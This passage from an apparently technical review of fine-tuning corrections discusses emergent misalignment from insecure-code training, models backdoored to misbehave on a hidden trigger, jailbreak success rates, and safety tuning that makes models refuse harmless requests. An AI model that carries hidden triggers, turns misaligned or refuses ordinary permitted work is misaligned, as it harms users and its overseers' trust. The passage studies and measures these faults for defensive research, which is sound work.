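OpenAI's results may show the same problem. The model that Wang and colleagues repaired with health advice remained more likely to write flawed code than the one they repaired with secure code. Training on health advice had stopped the misconduct from spreading but had done less to correct the flawed coding that started it. Examples from the setting where a fault arose may therefore remove it more effectively, while examples from elsewhere tend to suppress its wider effects.

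Looking inside a model may reveal a fault that its answers to test questions don't show. When only 5% of the training data was bad, OpenAI's misalignment test gave a score of zero, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active. A maintainer with a suitable autoencoder could check such a feature before and after a correction. If the answers improve but the feature stays active, the fault probably remains.

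In another *Safety at One Shot* experiment, however, a single refusal example apparently succeeded where thousands of chat examples had left the fault in place. The researchers trained models to misbehave mainly when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. The refusal example didn't include the trigger, yet it reduced harmful answers to triggered prompts from 92.7% to zero on Llama and to 10.6% on Qwen.

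The two studies measured different things, which may account for this. Refusing a harmful request directly contradicts answering it, and any harmful request will test whether the model refuses. Friendly chat doesn't contradict anything a model might say inside a code template. If this explanation is right, the best protection against a hidden fault is to include corrections that directly oppose it and to test the model in the settings where it went wrong. The maintainers would therefore keep some of their forty prompts out of training, then retest the model on them with the original system prompt, format and subject matter.

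### An experiment to separate restoring from teaching

None of these studies gives the same small correction to two models that differ only in whether they once knew the right behaviour. The artificial sequences that Askin and colleagues designed would suit this well, because the researchers control everything the network learns, including its pretraining. Suppose that each prompt is a list of items, and that the correct answer is the last item while the wrong answer is the first. Three networks of the same size would have different histories:

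1. The first sees only wrong answers in pretraining.
2. The second sees both kinds in pretraining, but never learns to prefer the correct one.
3. The third sees both kinds, and then learns to prefer the correct one.

All three would next train on wrong answers until they gave them equally often. Each would then receive one, ten, 100 or 1,000 correct examples of the same length, with several runs at each size. The number of examples a network needs to reach, say, 90% correct answers on new lists would measure the difficulty of the correction. The value of having learned the behaviour before is

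$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{restore}}}{n_{\text{teach}}}$$

where $n_{\text{restore}}$ is the number that the third network needs and $n_{\text{teach}}$ the number that the second needs. If the third needed ten examples and the second 200, the earlier training would have saved 95% of the work. Comparing the first network with the second would show how much depends on pretraining alone. This matters because the case for small hand-written datasets assumes that pretraining has already supplied the behaviour.

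This experiment could also use real language models. OpenAI has trained a "helpful-only" GPT-4o on data without refusals or safety-related requests. Researchers could weaken the refusals of an ordinary GPT-4o until both models answered harmful requests at the same rate, then train both on the same ten refusals. If only the ordinary model started refusing more often, the small number of examples in *Safety at One Shot* would be little evidence of how many are needed to teach new behaviour. If both did, earlier safety training would matter less than it now appears to, and what the models learned in pretraining would be the likelier explanation.

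The researchers could then use the same models to test how long the correction lasts. They would train each corrected model on a harmless task such as summarising and measure its behaviour at regular intervals, using both ordinary prompts and cues from the bad training. If alignment is elastic in the way Ji and colleagues describe, the model that never saw correct answers in pretraining should be the first to stop giving them.

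## Whether choosing examples carefully beats taking them at random

The single refusal that repaired several models came from a search through 256 candidates. Teams with more data also have to choose which examples to use. A company might have logs of 60,000 user requests, but its experts may have time to judge answers to only 300 of them. A student might have downloaded 259,000 labelled preference pairs but have time to train on only 30,000. The simplest way to choose is at random. Selection methods instead rank the examples by some score. They are worth using only if the chosen set trains a better model than a random set of the same size, by enough to justify the extra work of scoring.

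The company is choosing what to label, a task known as active learning. It can see the requests and a model's answers to them, but it doesn't yet know which answers people would prefer. The student is choosing what to train on from data that is already labelled, so they can use the labels to score examples and, for instance, drop pairs where the preferred answer looks worse than the other one. Good selection would save the company experts' time and the student computing time.

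### How the scores work

The most direct score is a quality rating, which a language model or reward model gives to each candidate. The selector then keeps the highest-rated ones. DEITA, for example, uses a 13-billion-parameter model to score every example once for quality and once for complexity. Because the model rates each example independently, selecting on quality alone could fill the training set with 500 excellent refusals of the same request.

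Diversity scores are meant to prevent this. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, turn each preference pair into a vector. They run both responses through the model, average the hidden states for each, and subtract the dispreferred average from the preferred one. The result roughly describes the direction in which the pair would push the model. Their method then adds pairs one at a time, favouring those that most increase a determinant, which measures how much space the chosen pairs span. For two pairs, the determinant is

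$$\det = q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-k^2)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the strengths of the two pairs' signals and $k$ is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Suppose the set already contains a pair with strength 1. A candidate with strength 1.5 and similarity 0.9 gives a determinant of 0.43. A candidate with strength 1 and similarity 0.2 gives 0.96, so the method takes the weaker but less redundant candidate.

Difficulty scores measure how far the model is from the right answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) have the untrained model answer each prompt, then subtract the answer's similarity to the unsafe response in the pair from its similarity to the safe one. If the answer's similarity is 0.8 to the safe response and 0.3 to the unsafe one, the pair scores 0.5 and is easy. If the similarities are reversed, it scores −0.5 and is hard.

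Another approach is to choose pairs by margin, or how much better one response is than the other. In UltraFeedback, about half of the pairs have ratings less than one point apart. Pang and colleagues divided the dataset into three groups by margin and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Wider margins produced better models. But the small-margin pairs were useful for SFT on the preferred responses, so a pair's value also depends on the training method.

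A margin requires two responses that someone has already rated. Preference variance, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, can rank prompts before anyone labels them. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt (five in their experiments), and a reward model gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$. The variance is then

$$\text{PVar} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\hat{p}_{ij}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2, \qquad \hat{p}_{ij}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

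Here $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that a person would prefer response $i$ to response $j$. If there are only two responses and their scores differ by 0.2, the probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45, and the variance is 0.0025. If the scores differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the variance is 0.145, out of a maximum of 0.25.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, measured with the model's own preferences. Training on a prompt with very low variance therefore can't change the model much. The proof doesn't show that training on a high-variance prompt improves the model, because a large update can also be harmful.

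Gradient influence addresses that problem by estimating whether training on an example would help with a chosen target. The target might be a few of the maintainers' forty prompts with correct answers. The score is an inner product:

$$I(d) = \mathbf{g}_{\text{target}}\cdot\mathbf{g}_{d}$$

The gradient of the loss on training example $d$ is $\mathbf{g}_d$, and the gradient of the loss on the target is $\mathbf{g}_{\text{target}}$. Training on $d$ moves the weights a small step against $\mathbf{g}_d$, so the target loss falls by roughly the step size times $I(d)$.

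Suppose a model has only two weights and the target gradient is (2, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Influence | Effect of a step of 0.01 on the target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 | Falls by 0.035 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1 | Rises by 0.01 |
| C | (1, −2) | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0 | No change |
| D | (6, −3) | 2 × 6 + 1 × (−3) = 9 | Falls by 0.09 |

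D has the highest score because its gradient is so long, although A's gradient points almost exactly in the target's direction and D's does not. A high score can therefore come from an example that also changes the model in ways unrelated to the target.

### Evidence that selection helps

*DOG-DPO* reports some of the largest gains over random choice. Each method chose 30,000 preference pairs (11.6%) from a pool of 259,000 that combined five safety datasets. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed, averaged over four tests of resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks.

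| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.6 | 61.6 |
| Random 30,000 | 81.1 | 69.2 |
| DEITA's 30,000 | 82.9 | 67.7 |
| 30,000 from clustering similar pairs | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| DOG-DPO's 30,000 | 96.6 | 77.3 |
| All 259,000 | 97.7 | 74.4 |

On Llama, DOG-DPO did nearly as well as training on the full pool, though the full pool had a better average on two further tests, of truthfulness and toxicity (0.603 against 0.576). When the researchers dropped the diversity term and ranked pairs by strength alone, the success rate of one kind of jailbreak rose from 2.9% to 21.4%.

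The advantage was smaller on a larger model. With Llama-3.1-8B and LoRA, random selection reduced the success rate of the same jailbreak from 81.7% to 6.5%, and DOG-DPO reduced it to 0.2%. The main tables don't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether training on easy examples before hard ones (a curriculum) could make up for having fewer examples. They began with open models whose built-in refusals had been removed. They sorted the preference pairs by difficulty, split them into three stages, and gradually added harder pairs within each stage. After each stage, the trained model became the new DPO reference.

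Llama-3-8B's harmful response rate, averaged over three benchmarks, was 23.6% after standard DPO on all the data. With the curriculum, it was 10.3% using 75% of the data and 12.3% using 50%. Qwen3-8B's rate was 32.9% after standard DPO and 16.1% with the curriculum using 75% of the data, but it rose to 46.0% when the curriculum used only 50%. Each figure comes from one run, and in the main experiments the results for standard DPO on Qwen had a standard deviation of about ten points between runs on one of these benchmarks.

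This is evidence about the order of training more than about selection, because the researchers drew the smaller sets at random within each level of difficulty. They also didn't run standard DPO on 75% or 50% of the data, so we can't tell how much performance standard DPO would have lost with less data.

Guo and colleagues compared training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance to training on a random half, using two models and two datasets. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model to a fixed opponent, after correcting for answer length. The high-variance half did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. They describe the labels in this test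 as human, although UltraFeedback's scores come from language models.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the pairs with the highest influence scores are not the best ones to choose. They scored 5,000 pairs against a validation set of 3,000 and divided them into thirds by score. They then continued training two small models on each third and measured the loss on 300 new pairs. Training on low-influence pairs made the loss rise. Training on high-influence pairs made it fall at first and then rise, which suggests the models were overfitting to a narrow set of preferences. The loss fell steadily only with the middle third. The researchers think the validation set is itself an imperfect record of what people want, so the pairs that match it best also match its quirks.

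Exact influence was too slow to compute for larger models, so the paper used two faster scores instead and kept pairs in the middle range of both. One score is the DPO margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The other is the difference between the current model's loss on a pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation set. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model to its starting point on AlpacaEval.

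| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 score | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% chosen by reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by the two cheaper scores | 87.1% | 71.5% |

This comparison is more convincing than most because it includes a random set of the same size and two simpler methods. On Qwen, a random 64% of the data did as well as the full dataset, so matching the full dataset with a selected subset of that size would not have shown that the selection method helped.

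### Evidence for random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to careful selection. It tests two ways of choosing what to label. In each round, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a selector picks pairs of answers, and a judge labels them. The model then trains on those pairs with DPO before writing answers for the next round. The active method first chooses the prompts where the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the widest DPO margin. The alternative picks pairs at random under the same labelling budget.

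Oh and colleagues used four models with up to 7 billion weights and three datasets of 10,000 examples, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5. They ran every setting three times with different random seeds. The table gives the averages for the harmlessness data, judged by GPT-5-mini, and for the general instructions, judged by GPT-5. General ability is the change in accuracy over seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

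| Model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2B, GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The win rate compares the trained model with its starting point, so active selection produced no improvement in the last row. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and dataset, including all six that used a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences were well within the variation between seeds.

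With the weaker judges, general ability collapsed in some runs while the win rate stayed high. In one run on Gemma-2B, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to nothing, yet the judge preferred the resulting model to the original more than 70% of the time.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help prevent such collapses in fragile models. On the harmlessness data, random choice led to an average loss of more than nine points of ability in three settings, whereas active selection never did. But their results on general instructions don't support this. With the two open reward models as judges, each method had a loss of that size in three of six settings. Active selection may have avoided such losses on the harmlessness data by luck, since one bad seed out of three can produce an average that large.

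The study tests only one active method, which has no diversity term, so it doesn't refute *DOG-DPO*. But *DOG-DPO* also reports cases where selection did worse than random choice. On Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreak that succeeded 6.5% of the time after random choice succeeded 24.4% of the time after DEITA selected the most impressive examples from a pool of 259,000 pairs. DEITA also did worse than random choice on the three other tests reported for that model.

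### Why the results conflict

The quality of the examples being chosen from probably explains much of the disagreement. Before training, Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the safety of responses in two widely used datasets. In one, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two responses was safer. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators had often chosen the more helpful one. For example, when a user asked for a senator's home address, the preferred response was "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one was a refusal. Of 92,840 pairs, only 10,931 had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

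A random sample from such a pool mostly trains the model on the wrong behaviour, so almost any sensible filter will beat it. LIMA's gain from filtering Stack Exchange answers fits this pattern. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the model wrote new answers and one judge labelled all of them by the same standard, which left far fewer bad labels for a filter to remove.

Filtering on one signal may not be enough, though. Djuhera and colleagues found they needed to combine prompt quality with the reward model's scores for the two responses. The choice of dataset also matters, even before any filtering. A Llama model that averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks rose to 54.0 after training on the best of their five datasets, but only to 50.2 after training on the worst.

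The choice of baseline also explains some of the conflict. The preference-variance study compares its best 10% of prompts with the full dataset, but not with a random 10%. A smaller set can beat the full dataset even when it is chosen at random. On Pythia-410M, a very small model, Zhang, Wang and colleagues got a win rate of 76.6% with a random 56% of the data and 73.5% with all of it. A single random draw can also be unlucky. In one of Oh and colleagues' settings, the win rate with randomly chosen examples had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points over three seeds.

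The value of an example also depends on the model. GPT-4's scores helped Zhang, Wang and colleagues choose data for Llama but not for Qwen. When they computed their own scores separately for each model, the selected sets overlapped more within a model family than across families. A published list of the "best" examples may therefore be useful only for the model that produced the scores, and perhaps only at that stage of its training.

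### When scoring costs more than training

Many papers report how many examples a selection method saves but not how much computation the selection takes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give enough detail to estimate both for Llama-3.2-1B on one H100 processor. Running 5,000 pairs once through the model took about 2.5 minutes. DPO training also needs a run through the reference model and a backward calculation, which usually takes about twice as long as a forward run. One training pass should therefore take about four times as long, or 10 minutes.

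The table compares three ways of using the 5,000 pairs. Both selection methods first train the model for one pass on all the pairs, keep 64% of them, then train for two passes on those. The scoring times are measured, and the other times are estimates.

| Minutes spent on | Exact influence | Two cheaper scores | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass over all pairs | 10 | 10 | — |
| Training a copy on 3,000 validation pairs | — | 6 | — |
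| Scoring | 598 | 5 | — |
| Final training, two passes | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 621 | 34 | 20 |

Computing exact influence takes about 30 times as long as training on the whole pool. The faster scores take only five minutes to compute, but with the preparation they need, the total is still higher than without selection. Tripling the estimated training times wouldn't change how the methods rank. Selecting data therefore doesn't save computing power, though it may still produce a better model.

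Choosing data can save time overall if the selection is reused. Each further training run on 64% of the data saves about seven minutes, so the scores that are quicker to compute make up for their computing time after three runs, while exact influence takes more than 80. A team that expects to try thirty combinations of settings on one model could reasonably spend half an hour choosing its data first.

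Some methods need little compute upfront. To select examples, DOG-DPO runs each response through the model once and does no training. It selected its 30,000 pairs in under 24 minutes. Selection and the final training together were more than six times faster than training on all 259,000 pairs.

Computing time may hardly matter to a team choosing what to label. Oh and colleagues' active method took 181 seconds per round, compared with nine for random choice. Assuming the processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. An expert paid $150 an hour who spends two minutes labelling a pair costs $5 per label, so the method would pay for itself if it saved one label every 26 rounds. The stronger objection is that the experiments gave little sign that it would save any labels.

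### When selection is likely to pay

Careful selection most clearly beats random sampling when most of the pool is wrong or irrelevant. Suppose only 300 of 60,000 preference pairs concern flattery. A random sample of 300 would contain one or two of them on average, so a team correcting flattery would have to search for the rest. The studies above mostly concern general helpfulness or safety, where far more of the pool is relevant, so they probably understate the value of selection for a narrow fault. A text search or a classifier may be enough to find the relevant pairs, and gradient influence could help when the fault has no obvious keywords.

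Bad labels are also worth removing before ranking examples. The student with 259,000 pairs could read a random hundred. If thirty have the wrong response marked as better, a filter for that error is likely to help more than a measure of diversity. If nearly all are labelled correctly, removing duplicates and drawing at random from each topic would provide much of the variety that more complex methods aim for.

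Selection is less likely to be worth the effort when the pool is clean, the model is already capable, and another model can label new examples cheaply. It won't help the maintainers with forty prompts, who should train on every example they don't need for testing. A team that wants to try a selection method should compare it with at least three random sets of the same size, train on each set for the same number of steps, and test the results with a judge that wasn't used in the selection.

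## What a small correction costs the rest of the model, and how to measure it

Training on even well-chosen examples changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Suppose a team trains a model on 50 dialogues in which the assistant contradicts a false claim. The model might memorise those dialogues and still accept false claims that weren't in them. It might lose an unrelated ability, such as ending an answer in a format that other software can read. Or it might overapply the correction and contradict users who are right. A good result on a test for one of these problems doesn't rule out a serious case of another.

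### Memorising and forgetting

A model with billions of weights can fit 50 examples almost perfectly without learning what they have in common. The usual sign is that loss keeps falling on the training examples but starts to rise on similar, unseen ones. This sign is unreliable for long answers, since LIMA's perplexity rose while its answers were getting better. Giving the model new prompts and reading what it writes is safer.

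Memorisation is easy to miss if the test overlaps with the training data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models from three companies to reason in Greek. They later found that 175 of their 450 logic questions shared a sequence of 13 words with the training pool. Removing those questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, which suggests some had memorised far more than others.

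A fine-tuned model can score lower on a benchmark without having lost knowledge. In one comparison, all 12 fine-tuned models scored about 3.0 points below the original model on common sense. When the researchers asked for a single letter instead of a reasoned answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points above the original. They had kept the knowledge but did worse when they had to reason at length. A team that sees a drop on a benchmark should therefore read some of the wrong answers before adding training data to restore lost knowledge.

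### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training provides the best evidence on corrections that spread too far. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) started with 20,000 general instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples of safe responses to dangerous requests. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote these responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mixture with LoRA for four passes through the data.

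Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 safety examples lowered the average harmfulness score that a separate model assigned to the answers, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered it substantially. The researchers chart these averages but don't give a rate of unsafe answers, so the improvement is hard to compare with the 44 out of 50.

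After training with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the mixture, the model responded with unnecessary caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" and questions about killing weeds. Standard benchmarks did not detect this. Accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions, for example, went from 77.2% to 77.1%. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

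Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested that remedy on newer models that already refused most harmful requests. They had Llama-3-8B answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times, and ranked the prompts by how often its answers were harmful. They then trained the model on the 1,194 hardest prompts, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. In another version, they alternated these with 1,194 harmless prompts written in the same elaborate role-play style, paired with helpful answers. As a control, they trained a version only on ordinary harmless prompts.

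| Training data for Llama-3-8B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse nearly a third of ordinary requests. The control shows that fine-tuning itself did not cause this. Adding look-alikes cut the increase in refusals by more than half, but the model still refused ordinary requests three times as often as before training. Adding them also let three more jailbreaks in every hundred succeed. On a smaller Llama model, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 5.1% to 55.1% with jailbreaks alone and fell to 19.0% with look-alikes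 added.

The last two rows are also relevant to data selection. Training on the hardest jailbreaks made the model safer than training on a random selection, but the model also refused many more look-alikes. When a selection method improves the target behaviour, part of the gain may come from a stronger side effect.

### Why correct labels don't prevent it

A harmful request consists mostly of harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove only the harmful intent from such requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request to open a cabinet and retrieve documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without built-in refusals refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After fine-tuning on the harmful originals with refusals as answers, it refused all the cleaned requests and 96.4% of loose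 paraphrases that no longer mentioned details like the cabinet.

One might expect the problem to disappear once the training data also contains harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of why it often doesn't. For a harmless look-alike, let $m$ be the logarithm of the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of the helpful answer. One training step on harmful requests changes it by approximately

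$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(\mathbf{g}_{\text{refuse}}-\mathbf{g}_{\text{answer}})\cdot\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}$ is the gradient from refusing the harmful requests, and $\mathbf{g}_{\text{refuse}}$ and $\mathbf{g}_{\text{answer}}$ are the gradients that training would compute from refusing the look-alike and from answering it. In an invented example with two weights, $\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}$ is (2, 1), $\mathbf{g}_{\text{refuse}}$ is (1.5, 0.5) and $\mathbf{g}_{\text{answer}}$ is (0.5, −0.5). The difference in brackets is then (1, 1), and its dot product with $\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}$ is 3. A step of size 0.01 therefore raises $m$ by 0.03, which increases the odds of refusing the look-alike by about 3%. If the gradients stayed the same, 100 such steps would multiply those odds by about 20.

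Training on the look-alikes pushes the model the other way, but less consistently. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from different harmful requests were similar, so their effects added up, while those from look-alikes pointed in many directions. To correct this, the researchers remove the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies along the main directions of the harmful-request gradients. They also add a loss that keeps the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. They report a relative reduction in over-refusal of up to 14% compared with the next-best method, without a loss of safety.

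Teams can also try to reduce over-refusal without retraining. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tests three such methods on four Llama models. All three made the models answer more safe prompts and more unsafe ones, although the trade-off was better for Llama 3.1 than for its predecessors.

### Contrasting cases and ordinary examples

Two kinds of additional data can limit the side effects of a correction. Contrasting cases resemble the examples of the fault but require the opposite response, such as the true version of the pasta claim. Ordinary examples are unrelated to the fault and help preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

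Ordinary examples and cleaned requests with helpful answers are not interchangeable as training data. Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests, adding either about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples or 248 of their cleaned requests with helpful answers to the training data. The table shows how many harmless prompts each version refused.

| Harmless prompts | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 contrasting cases |
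|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Grade-school maths | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Requests that look dangerous | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The contrasting cases worked far better with about a ninetieth of the data. They also weakened the correction slightly, and the model answered 8.0% of harmful requests on one benchmark instead of 1.4%. In Xue and colleagues' figures, refusals for this model are above the level of the untrained model on every benchmark, although they write that their method brings refusals below that level.

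The failure with ordinary examples is surprisingly severe, because Bianchi and colleagues used a similar mixture and their models still answered general instructions. The result may depend on how Xue and colleagues weighted the two kinds of data, or on how they counted refusals, which was by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Gupta and colleagues also found that look-alikes reduce over-refusal, using different models and a different measure. But they never mixed jailbreaks with ordinary harmless prompts, so their results don't show whether look-alikes work better than ordinary examples.

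Ordinary examples mainly protect against forgetting. They are easy to produce, because the original model can generate the answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept 5,211 English examples in a training set of 118,092 to preserve their models' English. A Qwen model trained on a later version of this data averaged 85.2 on five English benchmarks, compared with 85.1 before training. That version also paired Greek problems with their English originals, and the researchers used LoRA, so the 5,211 examples may only partly explain this result.

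Their project also shows how a small addition can repair damage from a large dataset. After training, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B left out the final line that the prompt asked for, such as "The answer is B", in 70% of its answers to Greek questions. The researchers trained it on the same mixture plus 2% extra examples of short answers ending in that line, and the omission rate fell to 26%. The model's average on nine Greek benchmarks, which had dropped from 61.2 to 53.9, recovered to 58.0. Its English average, which had dropped from 75.7 to 68.0, rose to 76.7.

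Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute most of the lost ability to formatting. That explanation is less certain than the improvement, because these benchmarks compare the probabilities of possible answers and don't require the model to write a final line. Chance may also have contributed. When the researchers trained a Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, it left out the final line in 10%, 41% and 3% of answers. The fall from 70% to 26% is only slightly larger than that range, although Gpt-OSS may vary less from run to run. The examples were also part of the full training mixture, so the result doesn't show that the same 2% would have worked as a separate repair after training.

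### Smaller changes to the weights

Changing the model less also limits the damage. The total change depends mainly on the number of training steps and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With 50 examples in batches of five, each pass takes ten steps, so three passes take 30. If the model already handles unseen examples well after the second pass, the third may add side effects with little further benefit.

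*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* measured how much of a task a model learns if training stops before misalignment appears. The researchers trained models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, saved copies along the way, and looked for the last copy in each run that had no statistically significant misalignment on other subjects. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93.3% after eight of 40 steps, just before the model's behaviour on other subjects deteriorated.

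OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such intermediate copies, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. The misalignment that insecure code had caused fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

Early stopping works only if the model learns the intended lesson before the side effect. When the training data was reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. No stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task. The questions about harm were too close to what the training taught. An early-stopped model that passes the test can also have a fault the test missed. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

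Early stopping may also fail to prevent over-refusal, because the model could learn it at the same time as it learns to refuse harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B became more likely to refuse harmless prompts early in safety training. This is thin evidence, since the researchers followed only three prompts in detail, one of each kind. But it fits the gradient explanation, in which every step towards refusing harmful requests also moves the model towards refusing harmless ones that resemble them.

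LoRA also limits how much the model changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite earlier work in which LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning for the same gain on the target task, and they consider this one reason their models kept their general abilities. LoRA is therefore the better default for 50 examples, though it still raised perplexity sharply on some models in the FORGE experiments.

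A drift penalty targets the model's output instead of its weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The second term compares the original model's token probabilities with those of the model in training, usually on ordinary prompts, and $\lambda$ weights the difference. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If training shifts these to 0.85 and 0.15, the penalty at that position is about 0.011. If it shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.226. The second shift is six times as large as the first, but its penalty is about twenty times as large, so the term restrains large changes much more strongly than small ones.

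With LoRA, the penalty needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the original. The penalty preserves behaviour only on the kinds of prompts the team computes it on, and if $\lambda$ is too large, the model won't learn the correction. DPO's $\beta$ parameter imposes a related restraint, but only on the responses in the preference dataset.

### How much a small test can show

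Suppose the original model fails in 22 of 100 trials and the corrected one in 15 of another 100. This looks like a reduction of almost a third. The uncertainty in the difference between two failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $n$ separate trials each, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

and the true difference usually lies within about two of these standard errors.

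| Trials per model | Failures | Standard error | Plausible range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 and 15 | 5.5 points | −4 to 18 points |
| 1,000 | 220 and 150 | 1.7 points | 4 to 10 points |

With 100 trials per model, these rates don't rule out the possibility that the correction made the model slightly worse, but with 1,000 they are good evidence of an improvement. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size requires about 480 trials per model.

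Even a model with a perfect score may sometimes fail. If its true failure rate is $p$, it passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 100 trials, this probability is 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so 100 passes are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Twenty passes in 20 trials rule out only rates above about 14%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it to report that the original models, which never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, would do so at most 0.3% of the time.

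These formulas assume independent trials, but answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose each of ten prompts is run ten times. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 100 answers carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding prompts therefore helps more than collecting more answers per prompt.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt is still useful for finding rare failures. Of the 5,000 jailbreaks that Gupta and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B, more than 400 succeeded exactly once in 64 attempts. Trying each of those prompts only once would nearly always have given a safe answer.

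### Paired comparisons and repeated runs

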